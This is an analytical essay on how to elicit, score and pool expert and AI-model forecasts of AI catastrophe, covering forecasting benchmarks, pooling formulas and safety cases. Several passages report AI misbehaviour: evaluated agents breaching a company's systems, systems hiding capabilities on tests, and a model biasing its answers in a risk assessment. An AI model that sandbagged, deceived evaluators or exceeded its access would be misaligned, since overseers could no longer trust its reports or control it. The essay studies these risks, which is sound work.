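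In the 2022 tournament, participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Good judgment may help people both predict others' forecasts and estimate these risks, in which case the lower estimates deserve more trust.

But the same result would appear if people assumed that others think as they do. Suppose the median estimate on a panel is 1%, and each member predicts that the median will equal their own estimate. Members who said 1% will then predict the median exactly, while those who said 20% will be far off. On a panel of safety researchers with a median of 20%, the same habit would make the members who said 20% the best predictors. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated others' long-range forecasts, which fits this explanation. We can't tell from the scores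 alone which explanation is right.

Reciprocal scoring therefore ends up closer to the aim of representing the community's opinion. Experts in the second stage of a seismic elicitation also estimate what their colleagues would say, but the purpose of that study is to find out what their colleagues think. If the aim is accuracy, the group's opinion is only a proxy for the truth, and how good a proxy it is depends on how accurate the group is. A score for predicting other people is quite useful to an analyst who wants to represent the field, because it identifies the experts who know what the field believes.

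### AI forecasters on ordinary questions

AI systems can answer far more questions than people can, so researchers can quickly build long forecasting records for them. Researchers first have to avoid leakage, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes as a model using information from after the date of the forecast. If a model is asked in 2026 to predict a 2024 election, its training data may include the result. The safest remedy is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the outcomes.

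ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on "dataset" questions, which come from regularly published figures such as share prices, and "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025 superforecasters still had a modest lead, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future*. By July 2026 the best systems had caught up, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from Cassi AI came top and was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

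Contests on Metaculus support the same conclusion. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is indistinguishable from a tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

One weakness of the ForecastBench comparison is that the superforecasters last took part in July 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate from their old scores. It planned a new round for the autumn of 2026. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in the comparison worked largely alone instead of discussing and updating their forecasts in teams, as they normally do.

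A more important criticism is that the systems may be largely copying market prices. On market questions, every forecaster receives a recent market price along with the question. Good Judgment points out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 sets of forecasts were significantly less accurate than the price itself. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found none that were reliably more accurate, though the superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest.

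Dominus also compared the scores of the benchmark's own test models with and without the price. Higher scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 50.

| Forecaster on market questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Test models without the market price | 51.5 |
| Test models with the market price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price they receive | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

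The test models had almost no skill of their own on these questions, and when given the market price, they did worse than if they had copied it. The leading systems do their own research and are much better. But the table shows how much a good human estimate can improve a model's forecasts, and no such estimate exists for AI catastrophe. A prediction market can't pay out after human extinction, so its price on that question would mean very little.

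### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard of AI systems' forecasts of catastrophe. It uses the four eligible models that score highest on an index of general capability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale, and the institute publishes the median.

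These were the medians on 10 September 2026 for an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

| Period | Caused by AI | From any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The models' figures for AI imply that annual risk is highest in the 2030s and 2040s, at about 0.3%, compared with about 0.1% before 2030 and 0.14% from 2050 to the end of the century. Their estimates for 2050 and 2100 are two to three times those of LEAP's experts.

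The four models' forecasts for 2050 also differ, ranging from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The models come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so they probably share much of their training data and many of their errors. If the correlation between their errors is 0.7, the four models together provide about as much information as 1.3 independent ones.

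### Does the skill carry over?

The institute starts its argument for trusting these forecasts with the models' performance on ForecastBench. That performance is good evidence of how well the models forecast share prices and elections, but AIRO's questions differ from questions on those topics in several ways.

Some of the forecasts are conditional. Each model also estimates the risk assuming that AI capabilities over the next six months reach the top quarter of its forecast, which raises the median risk estimate for 2030 from 0.47% to roughly 0.67%. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Researchers Alexander consulted thought AI was improving at conditional questions but was still behind the best superforecasters.

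Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show what a policy would achieve. For example, countries might be much more likely to pass a strict AI law after a serious accident. A forecaster could then correctly give a higher chance of catastrophe if the law passes, even though the law itself reduces the risk. To study whether AI systems can distinguish causation from correlation, the institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv*, which researchers can replay from a saved position after changing a single decision. They can then observe counterfactual outcomes, which is impossible with real history, but the game is much simpler than the world.

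Alexander writes that human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Forecasters who expect slow progress will probably also predict AI catastrophe too late or give it too low a probability. As with the human forecasters, the size of the correction is unknown.

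There is hardly any track record for forecasts of distant and unprecedented events. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that researchers have much less data on how AI forecasters handle long-term, society-wide and very strange events than on how they handle elections and wars. Superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* think AI is strongest where data are plentiful and weaker where data are sparse.

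AIRO's forecasts of smaller harms may offer a partial check. Its dashboard covers cyber incidents, epidemics and misbehaving AI at lower levels of severity, one of which is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Events at the lowest levels may happen often enough for us to score the forecasts. As with frequent earthquakes, a good score there would be encouraging but would hardly test the judgments used to get from forecasting a costly cyberattack to forecasting the death of 800 million people.

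### Do the models echo published opinion?

Language models are trained on human writing, so their forecasts of catastrophe may largely repeat human ones. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had panels of language models estimate risks in a Delphi-style study. The results were close to those of human expert panels, and in one comparison the models' estimates were closer to a human panel's than two human panels' estimates were to each other.

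This result is promising for anyone who wants to represent the community's opinion, because it suggests that an analyst could approximate an expert panel in minutes instead of months. It doesn't help much with accuracy. If the models have learned the experts' opinions, they have also learned the experts' shared errors, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

AIRO's models aren't simply copying LEAP, since their 6% for 2050 is three times LEAP's figure, but they could be compromising among published estimates. They search the web, where they can find LEAP's 2%, the much higher estimates of some company leaders and everything in between. Their written rationales can't rule this out, because a model can give sound reasons for a number that it reached in another way.

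An analyst could adapt the test that Dominus applied to market prices by running the same models with and without access to published estimates of AI risk and measuring how much their answers change. A large change would suggest that the models mostly repeat the published estimates. A small change would be harder to interpret, because the models' training data also includes older estimates.

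## Which aim suits public policy?

A government that chooses policies by expected loss needs a single probability. Suppose a precaution costs $80 billion and would certainly prevent an AI catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of damage. The precaution is worth buying if the probability of the catastrophe without it is above 8%, because 8% of $1 trillion is $80 billion.

The answers from the panel of ten invented experts range from 0.1% to 90%, with a mean of 18.4% and a median of 5%. A minister will buy the precaution on the basis of the mean but not the median.

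The mean suits a minister who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, and it gives an expected damage of $184 billion. The median works more like a vote. Four of the ten experts put the risk above 8% and would support the precaution, while six would oppose it. With the mean, the two most worried experts can outweigh those six because they expect so much damage. Both summaries are defensible, but the choice between them is political, and whoever makes it should explain it publicly and be accountable for it.

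Errors in the probability can be expensive. If the best calibrated forecast is 5%, buying the precaution wastes $30 billion on average. If it is 18.4%, going without the precaution costs an extra $104 billion on average. The main argument for the accuracy aim is that a faithful account of expert opinion doesn't help the people who bear these losses if the experts are wrong. Clemen and Winkler (1999) write that the only reason to use several experts is to get as much information as possible. On that view, there is no reason to include an expert who adds no information.

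The choice of formula for pooling estimates affects the decision on only some precautions. The common formulas gave risks between 1.5% and 18.4% for this panel. A precaution that costs $10 billion is worth buying if the risk is above 1%, so it qualifies under all of these formulas, while one that costs $250 billion qualifies under none. A government should check where its threshold lies before debating formulas.

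Officials have used accuracy-weighted pooling to help make decisions. Cooke and colleagues report that one such method, the classical model, was a key aid to decisions during the 1995–2018 eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat and has informed policy on public health and aviation safety. But scientists have many chances to compare forecasts with events during an eruption that lasts for decades, and they don't have them for AI catastrophe.

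### Acceptance by opponents

Budnitz and colleagues wanted public policy to rest on the judgment of the whole informed community. One reason to agree is that AI rules are contested, and the people who lose from a rule have to live with it. A company that must delay a product may accept the decision more readily if the evidence includes the sceptics' view and shows how many experts hold it.

Unequal weights can make that acceptance harder, because few voters could trace how the formula settled a political dispute. Suppose the experts who said 50% and 90% do badly on some seed questions, and the analyst gives them no weight. The panel's mean falls from 18.4% to 5.5%, and the $80 billion precaution is no longer worth buying.

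But the weights don't have to be hidden, since Cooke's rational consensus requires everyone to agree on the method in advance. Even with equal weights, someone has to pick the panel, and opponents can attack that choice as easily as the choice of weights. A study that represents the community can also fail to win acceptance, as the Swiss plant owners' reaction to PEGASOS showed.

Governments should therefore publish how they chose and weighted their experts, whichever aim they pursue. The argument from acceptance favours the community aim most clearly when nobody can show that unequal weights improve accuracy, as with AI catastrophe.

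### What disagreement is worth

A pooled probability also hides how much a government could gain from research. Two panels can both have a mean of about 10% even if every expert on the first says 10%, while half of those on the second say 20% and half say 0.12%, like the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. With a threshold of 8%, the mean favours the precaution for both panels.

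Suppose that research could show which half of the divided panel is right before the government has to decide. If the worried half is right, the government buys the precaution for $80 billion. If the sceptical half is right, it skips the precaution and accepts an expected loss of $1.2 billion. If each half is equally likely to be right, the expected cost is $40.6 billion, compared with $80 billion without the research, so the research is worth up to $39.4 billion. The same research would be worth nothing with the united panel, because its members already agree.

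Real research seldom gives such a clear answer, and the catastrophe might happen while everyone waits. Reversible measures, such as a temporary licensing rule, are useful in that situation because they offer some protection during the research, and the government can drop them if the sceptics turn out to be right.

*Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, notes that experts' opinions are often more diverse than they appear in risk assessment reports. It recommends elicitation to find out where experts agree and disagree.

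### Should anyone combine experts who use different models?

Some researchers would rather not pool such experts' estimates at all. Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, objects that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is right. If seven in ten experts use the same model, giving that model a weight of 70% treats a headcount as evidence about the world. If a university trained more people to use the model, the model's weight would rise without any new data.

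In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan, who has run many elicitations on climate and energy, also prefers to show the range of expert judgment. If experts use very different models, Morgan warns, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgment. Morgan looks for people from every major school of thought rather than a statistically representative sample. This resembles the community aim, but without the weights a seismic integrator would assign.

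Morgan's firmest warning is against feeding combined distributions into non-linear models. Even multiplying averaged probabilities can give a misleading result. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if someone builds a dangerous system and the safeguards then fail. One expert puts these probabilities at 80% and 5%, and another puts them at 5% and 80%, so both think the risk is 4%. If an analyst averages the inputs first, each becomes 42.5%, and the risk comes out at 18%. That is far above the threshold for the $80 billion precaution, which both experts would reject.

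An analyst can avoid this mistake by working through each expert's model separately. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, similarly suggests that it may be best for analysts to keep differing judgments separate and see how each affects the assessment.

One reply is that a government combines the experts' estimates anyway when it decides, because it can have only one policy. If it buys the precaution, it acts as though the probability were above 8%. A government that never settles on a probability may also waste money. Suppose one ministry listens to worried experts and spends $80 billion to remove one cause of catastrophe, while another listens to sceptics and refuses to spend $30 billion to remove a second cause that everyone considers just as likely. Paying for the second precaution instead of the first would have removed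 as much risk for $50 billion less.

The reply is right that someone has to combine the views, but it doesn't follow that the analyst should do it. A minister who sees 20% and 0.12% side by side can ask how likely the worried group must be to be right before the precaution is worth buying. If that probability is *w*, the break-even point is

*w* × 20% + (1 − *w*) × 0.12% = 8%

which gives a *w* of about 40%. The minister can then tell the public, "We think there is at least a 40% chance that the worried experts are right." Opponents can argue with that statement much more easily than with a pooling formula. For a contested rule, the spread of informed opinion therefore belongs in the published evidence, and the single probability belongs in the minister's explanation of the decision. Where forecasts can be scored, as with the date of a milestone, the minister also has good reason to trust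 people with a strong record.

### How long should an estimate last?

The seismic committee aimed for results that would last five to ten years, which suits nuclear plants because they run for decades near faults that change very slowly. Stability also has advantages for AI policy, because companies can plan around a steady rule and the public may lose trust in an estimate that jumps whenever a new panel meets.

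But important new information about AI appears much more often. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which had advisers from more than 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence and found that the length of software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months. At that rate, task length would grow roughly 380-fold in five years.

Bengio and colleagues identified three conditions for severe loss of control, in which AI systems escape human control and people can regain it only at extreme cost, if at all. The systems would need sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. Based on evidence from before December 2025, the researchers judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities.

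By September 2026, a United Nations panel had described a real incident in very similar terms. AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. People stopped the incident, so it was far milder than the scenarios Bengio and colleagues had in mind. Still, anyone who had estimated the risk in February would have had good reason to revise the figure by the autumn.

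Five to ten years is therefore too long to go without revising an estimate of AI risk. The questions and the rules for choosing experts should stay the same, so that a change in the estimate reflects new evidence. Policy doesn't have to change every time the estimate does. If the estimate moves back and forth between 7% and 9%, a rule with a threshold of 8% will keep switching on and off. A government could instead impose the rule when the estimate rises above 8% and lift it only when the estimate falls below 4%.

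### Belief and Plausibility

Both aims usually lead to a probability, and some analysts question whether that is the right way to express what experts know. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that probability handles randomness well but is often unsuitable where ignorance dominates. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, usually human extinction.)

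Lohn uses a six-sided die as an example. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three. How strongly should you expect a star on the next roll?

- Belief measures the evidence for a star. You know of one starred side, so Belief is 1/6.
- Plausibility is what remains after you remove the evidence against a star. Two sides are certainly blank, so Plausibility is 4/6.
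- For the probability, you might extrapolate from the sides you have seen and say 1/3.

The probability depends on an assumption about the hidden sides. If you gave each an even chance of having a star, the probability would be 5/12 instead. You can calculate Belief and Plausibility without such an assumption, and the difference between them shows how much you don't know.

For AI, Lohn divides an expert's view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*), which add up to 1. Belief is *C*, Plausibility is *C* + *I*, and the probability is *C*/(*C* + *N*). Lohn applies this to the adversarial collaboration, with figures of 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned group. The two groups could give these very different probabilities even if they saw equally little evidence for a catastrophe:

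| Group | Certain it will happen (Belief) | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

In that case they would disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much remains unknown. Lohn doesn't think the groups actually believed this. The concerned group was impressed by cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out a less intelligent one, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. But nobody asked either group how much it thought remained unknown, so we can't fill in the table with real answers.

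The method still requires someone to choose a formula. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the experts' combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If they instead represent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other, and the contradictory combinations have a total weight of 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20, or 29%. Dempster's rule discards that 29% and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the 29% as ignorance.

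| The rest of each expert's view | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

With a threshold of 8%, these results could support opposite policies. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied outcomes, and cites Lotfi Zadeh, a critic of the theory. In Zadeh's best-known example, one doctor is 99% sure a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure it is concussion. Each gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Dempster's rule discards everything they disagree about, so the combined result is that the patient certainly has a tumour.

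Both rules also assume the experts have independent evidence, which AI experts mostly don't. For experts who have read the same material, Lohn suggests a form of logarithmic pooling, which gives a result close to an average of their views.

A wide gap between Belief and Plausibility may also leave a minister with no guidance. The 8% threshold lies between Belief and Plausibility for both groups in the table. A government that acted on Plausibility would pay for precautions against almost anything it knew little about. If it acted on Belief, it would wait for strong evidence of a catastrophe, which might come too late.

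Lohn recommends only that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Lohn mainly wants to make risk easier to understand and communicate, and doesn't claim in the brief that Belief and Plausibility are more accurate. The extra questions would take little effort and give policymakers information that a probability leaves out. In the flame retardant study, the experts could tick "very low confidence" but had no box for "I don't know", and they considered the distinction very important.

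### The criticism of public p(doom) figures

Most people hear about AI risk through the p(doom) figures of well-known individuals. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade was above 10%. Several journalists objected to the practice of giving such figures.

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Shendruk argues that such figures are based on reputation instead of data, that pooling them only turns many baseless numbers into one, and that they distract people from harms AI is already causing. The AI Incident Database has collected more than 1,600 reports of actual or near harm.

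This criticism is fair when applied to individual estimates, which serve neither aim. One person's estimate can't show what a field thinks, and nobody has scored these people's forecasts on comparable questions. The estimates also change as people repeat them. Shendruk's own article changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030".

The case against pooling is weaker. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were both far more accurate than the public on the questions that resolved, which counts against Shendruk's claim that studies show experts guess no better than anyone else. But those questions were mostly short-term. Morgan doubts that predictive expertise exists for outcomes that depend heavily on how individuals and societies behave, and AI catastrophe is partly such an outcome.

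Replacing the numbers with words would not help. Morgan reports that when senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on words proposed for its cancer guidelines, the lowest probability they would call "likely" varied among them by four orders of magnitude. A minister who heard that a catastrophe was "unlikely" would not know whether the risk was above 8%.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) asks what these forecasts are for. People often make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation. Even an accurate forecast may not be enough for a good decision. Harford retells the story of a mainframe company that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles.

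The same problem applies to AI. A government couldn't decide from an accurate 5% estimate for all catastrophes alone whether to spend money on screening DNA orders or on restricting AI agents' internet access. It would need separate estimates for each cause and some idea of how much each measure would reduce the risk.

### How official reports present disagreement

The International AI Safety Report gives no pooled probability for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe the consequences could be. The report attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it.

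This is close to what Morgan recommends, and it shows researchers which disputes to work on. But readers can't tell how many experts hold each view or what probabilities those experts have in mind. In the terms used in seismic hazard analysis, the report gives a rough range of views but not their center or body.

Bengio and colleagues do use numbers for the pace of AI progress. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The report gives the two figures separately, so readers can see that the estimate depends on which group they trust. It also describes four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, ranging from progress stalling to AI matching or surpassing people at cognitive tasks. Bengio and colleagues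 call all four plausible but don't assign them probabilities. A government can use these scenarios for contingency planning but not to decide how much to spend on each, because "plausible" is as vague as "likely".

Such caution is reasonable because the report makes no policy recommendations and its advisers come from countries that would probably accept very different levels of risk. A single probability would also suggest more agreement than exists.

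The United Nations panel is similarly careful in its brief on the Hugging Face incident. It neither predicts severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. This is a useful warning against reading a missing probability as zero. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the panel, so the similarity may partly reflect his judgment.

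Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A government can't weigh those dangers against each other without some idea of how likely the harm is. If official reports don't give a probability, each government has to estimate its own, and voters can't question that figure unless the government publishes it.

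## Which aim suits safety cases and decisions inside AI companies?

Governments mostly decide about AI in general, but a company has to decide whether to train, use or release a particular system. It can justify such a decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

A company might argue in a safety case that releasing an AI system will not greatly increase the damage from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Tests can show whether the system writes working malware, but not how many criminals would use it or how often victims' defences would stop them, so experts have to estimate these. Someone also has to judge how far to trust the whole argument.

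### Confidence in the argument

Doubt about the argument can matter more than the risk it calculates. Suppose a risk model puts the annual probability of a catastrophe at 0.01%. The company thinks there is a 1% chance that the risk model contains a serious mistake, in which case the probability would be 10%. The overall probability is then

0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 10% = 0.11%

This is about eleven times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

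Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a real source of such doubt. An AI system may do worse on tests than it could because the testers didn't try hard enough or the system hid its abilities. That one failure would make every scenario in the risk model look safer than it is. Murray and colleagues expect it to affect the results more than any other input.

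The number of claims also limits confidence. If a safety case needs ten independent claims to be true and the company is 99% sure of each, it can be only about 90% sure of all ten. To be 99% sure of the whole case, it would have to be 99.9% sure of each. If the claims tend to fail together, confidence in the whole case could be as high as 99%. Murray and colleagues note that simple methods of combining confidence often wrongly assume independence. They believe that giving a range for each estimate and simulating the results still allows confident conclusions. But the ranges cover only the uncertainties that the experts thought of.

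### A risk model made of expert estimates

For each scenario, Murray and colleagues multiply four numbers: how many groups attempt an attack, how often each group tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does. They split the probability of success into steps, such as breaking into a network and copying its data. They have tested the method mainly on cyberattacks.

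Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 criminal groups each attempt four attacks a year, 10% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If an AI system raises the figures to 60 groups, six attempts each, a 15% success rate and $1.2 million per success, the expected damage rises to about $65 million a year. The damage more than triples even though none of the four figures rises by more than half.

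The analysts first use incident reports and past rates to estimate what the figures would be without AI. They then choose a task from a benchmark and ask experts how the figures would change if that were the hardest task an AI system could reliably do. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a rough curve relating test scores to risk. Analysts can then use a new system's test score to estimate its risk without consulting the experts again.

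The experts follow the IDEA protocol, which has four steps:

- Investigate: each expert studies the risk model and the background data, makes an estimate alone and explains it in writing.
- Discuss: the organisers summarise the first estimates, and the experts discuss the largest disagreements.
- Estimate: each expert makes a second estimate, which may be the same as the first. They don't have to agree.
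- Aggregate: the organisers combine the second estimates.

For each quantity, the experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess. They then say how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies within that range. These questions are meant to reduce overconfidence. The whole process can take experts up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model.

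The organisers summarise the first estimates with medians to limit the influence of outliers, but Murray and colleagues combine the second estimates by simulation. In each of many runs, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's estimates and calculates the risk. The result is a linear opinion pool with equal weights, which still includes a lone expert's view of the total risk.

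Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad inputs. They changed three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario and rewrote the reasons to match. The reviewer objected to all three changes. For example, when the team raised the probability that attackers could run their code on a victim's machines from 50% to 85%, the reviewer suggested about 60%. This result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because there was only one reviewer, who knew that some values might be false. It also shows only that the reviewer's opinion was close to the team's, and both could be wrong.

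### Pooling step by step

Suppose a catastrophe requires two stages. Criminals must first obtain a dangerous tool, and the defences against it must then fail. Two experts give these probabilities:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Expert B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Average for each stage | 50% | 50% | 25% |

As Morgan warned, averaging each stage before multiplying can give a figure that neither expert believes, in this case 25% instead of 9%.

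Taking medians can make the error worse. For example, three experts might each think that a different one of three stages is the main obstacle. Each gives that stage a probability of 10% and the other two 90%, so each puts the total risk at 8.1%. Averaging the estimates for each stage and multiplying the averages gives 25%, but the median for every stage is 90%, which gives a total risk of 73%. All three experts believe that something will probably stop the catastrophe, but the medians don't reflect this because only one expert gives each stage a low probability.

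Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by using one expert's estimates at a time, which would give 9% in the two-stage example. That figure accurately represents what the experts think, but it may not be the best forecast. It is the right forecast if one of the experts is right about both stages. Suppose instead that each expert is equally likely to be right about each stage, regardless of who is right about the other. The four equally likely combinations then give risks of 9%, 9%, 81% and 1%, which average 25%.

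If A specialises in the first stage and B in the second, the best estimate may be 90% × 90%, or 81%, which is nine times the 9% that either expert believes. The right calculation therefore depends on the aim. An analyst should keep each expert's estimates together to represent opinion, but should first find out who knows most about each stage to make an accurate forecast.

The same choice arises in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that influence it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes such networks for AI risk. The single distribution of expert opinion it recommends would be the input for each uncertain quantity. An analyst who pooled opinion separately for the two stages above would get 25%, perhaps without noticing that neither expert believes that figure.

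Networks are attractive mainly because analysts can update them with evidence. One method treats an expert's opinion as if it were a certain number of past observations. Suppose experts think that 40% of phishing emails written by AI will get past a filter. An analyst counts this opinion as ten observed emails, four of which got through. In a test, 14 of 20 emails get through. The new estimate is (4 + 14)/(10 + 20), or 60%. If the analyst had counted the opinion as 100 emails, the estimate would have been 45%.

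*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* suggests basing this weight on the experts' confidence in their own estimates. That is risky because experts are often overconfident, and an overconfident panel would make the estimate slower to respond to test results. Scores on seed questions, as in Cooke's model, would be a better basis if analysts could find relevant questions. With any fixed weight, though, the starting opinion matters less as test results accumulate.

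### Language models as the panel

A Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three or four months, so companies that release AI systems every few months may find human panels too slow. Lorenz and Fritz's Scalable Delphi method is much faster. Five copies of a language model play different experts, such as a malware specialist and an intelligence analyst. Each makes an estimate and explains it. Another copy summarises the arguments without attributing them, and the five then revise their estimates.

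Lorenz and Fritz tested the language models on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a security benchmark and asked a panel to estimate it from the other agents' results, in a single round without discussion. For the two leading models they tested, the estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was about 5 or 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for always guessing the average of the other results. When the panels weren't given the names of the agents and benchmarks, their estimates were almost useless, so they had been using more than patterns in the numbers.

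This is good evidence that language models can estimate how an AI agent will do on a test when they have seen similar results, but the quantities in a safety case are often less like anything they have seen. Lorenz and Fritz also used language models to repeat a study in which experts estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, both models' median estimates were about 65 millimetres, while the human experts' median was 120. In the benchmark tests, the models' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

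One advantage of such a panel is that researchers can find and fix a badly worded question. In a ransomware study, the models' estimates of the average ransom were well below those of human experts. According to the background information, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, most of the gap disappeared. Reconvening a human panel to correct one question would have been much harder.

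The simulated experts vary less than their job titles suggest. In the first round of the ransomware study, estimates from different characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while estimates from the same character played by different models differed by 4.8. After discussion, the gap between characters fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models fell only to 4.4. Five characters played by one model are therefore closer to one opinion than to five, so an analyst looking for serious disagreement would do better to use several models and keep the first-round answers.

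Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts on AI risk modelling, add the concern that using AI to estimate the risk from AI is circular. A sufficiently capable system might recognise that it is taking part in a safety assessment and bias its answers. This is most worrying if the panel runs on the system that the company wants to release. Jackson and colleagues also expect policymakers to trust human experts more, even where language models forecast just as well. They suggest combining the models' estimates with human oversight.

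### When can experts judge safety?

Human experts are not always a reliable standard either. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) review research on expert judgments about the risk of major accidents and conclude that experts plausibly deserve special weight, but only on well-understood, local causal mechanisms. A civil engineer can calculate whether a bridge will bear a load, but someone who understands how carbon dioxide warms the planet has no comparable advantage in predicting how governments will respond.

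Experts also need feedback to learn from their mistakes, and major accidents are too rare to provide much. Even with feedback, experts may have only a small advantage over lay people. In one study, insurance underwriters were only slightly better at judging the kinds of risk they dealt with at work. Some safety standards set failure rates so low that nobody could measure whether a system meets them. Rae and Alexander argue that experts who put a probability on such a failure are really endorsing the design and the process behind it.

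A security engineer who has seen thousands of attacks can give a useful estimate of whether a filter will catch a familiar kind of malware. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems escaping human control on a catastrophic scale, so a safety case shouldn't depend heavily on an expert's estimate of that risk. It would be stronger if it relied on claims the company can test, such as whether the system can get out of a sealed computing environment.

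These findings seem to favour dividing a risk into small, familiar steps, although Rae and Alexander found mixed evidence on whether this improves forecasts. Experts are valuable partly because they understand how the parts of a problem fit together, and an analyst who gives them a finished list of steps wastes that knowledge. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts may imagine different attacks when they estimate the same step, so the combined figures may not describe any attack that could happen. Involving the experts in building the risk model should reduce both problems.

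Finding suitable people is difficult too. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that useful estimates require both deep knowledge of a field, such as biology, and a good understanding of AI, a combination few people have. Some suggested superforecasters as a partial substitute. It is still unclear whether such generalists can judge, for instance, how much an AI system would help with one step of a cyberattack.

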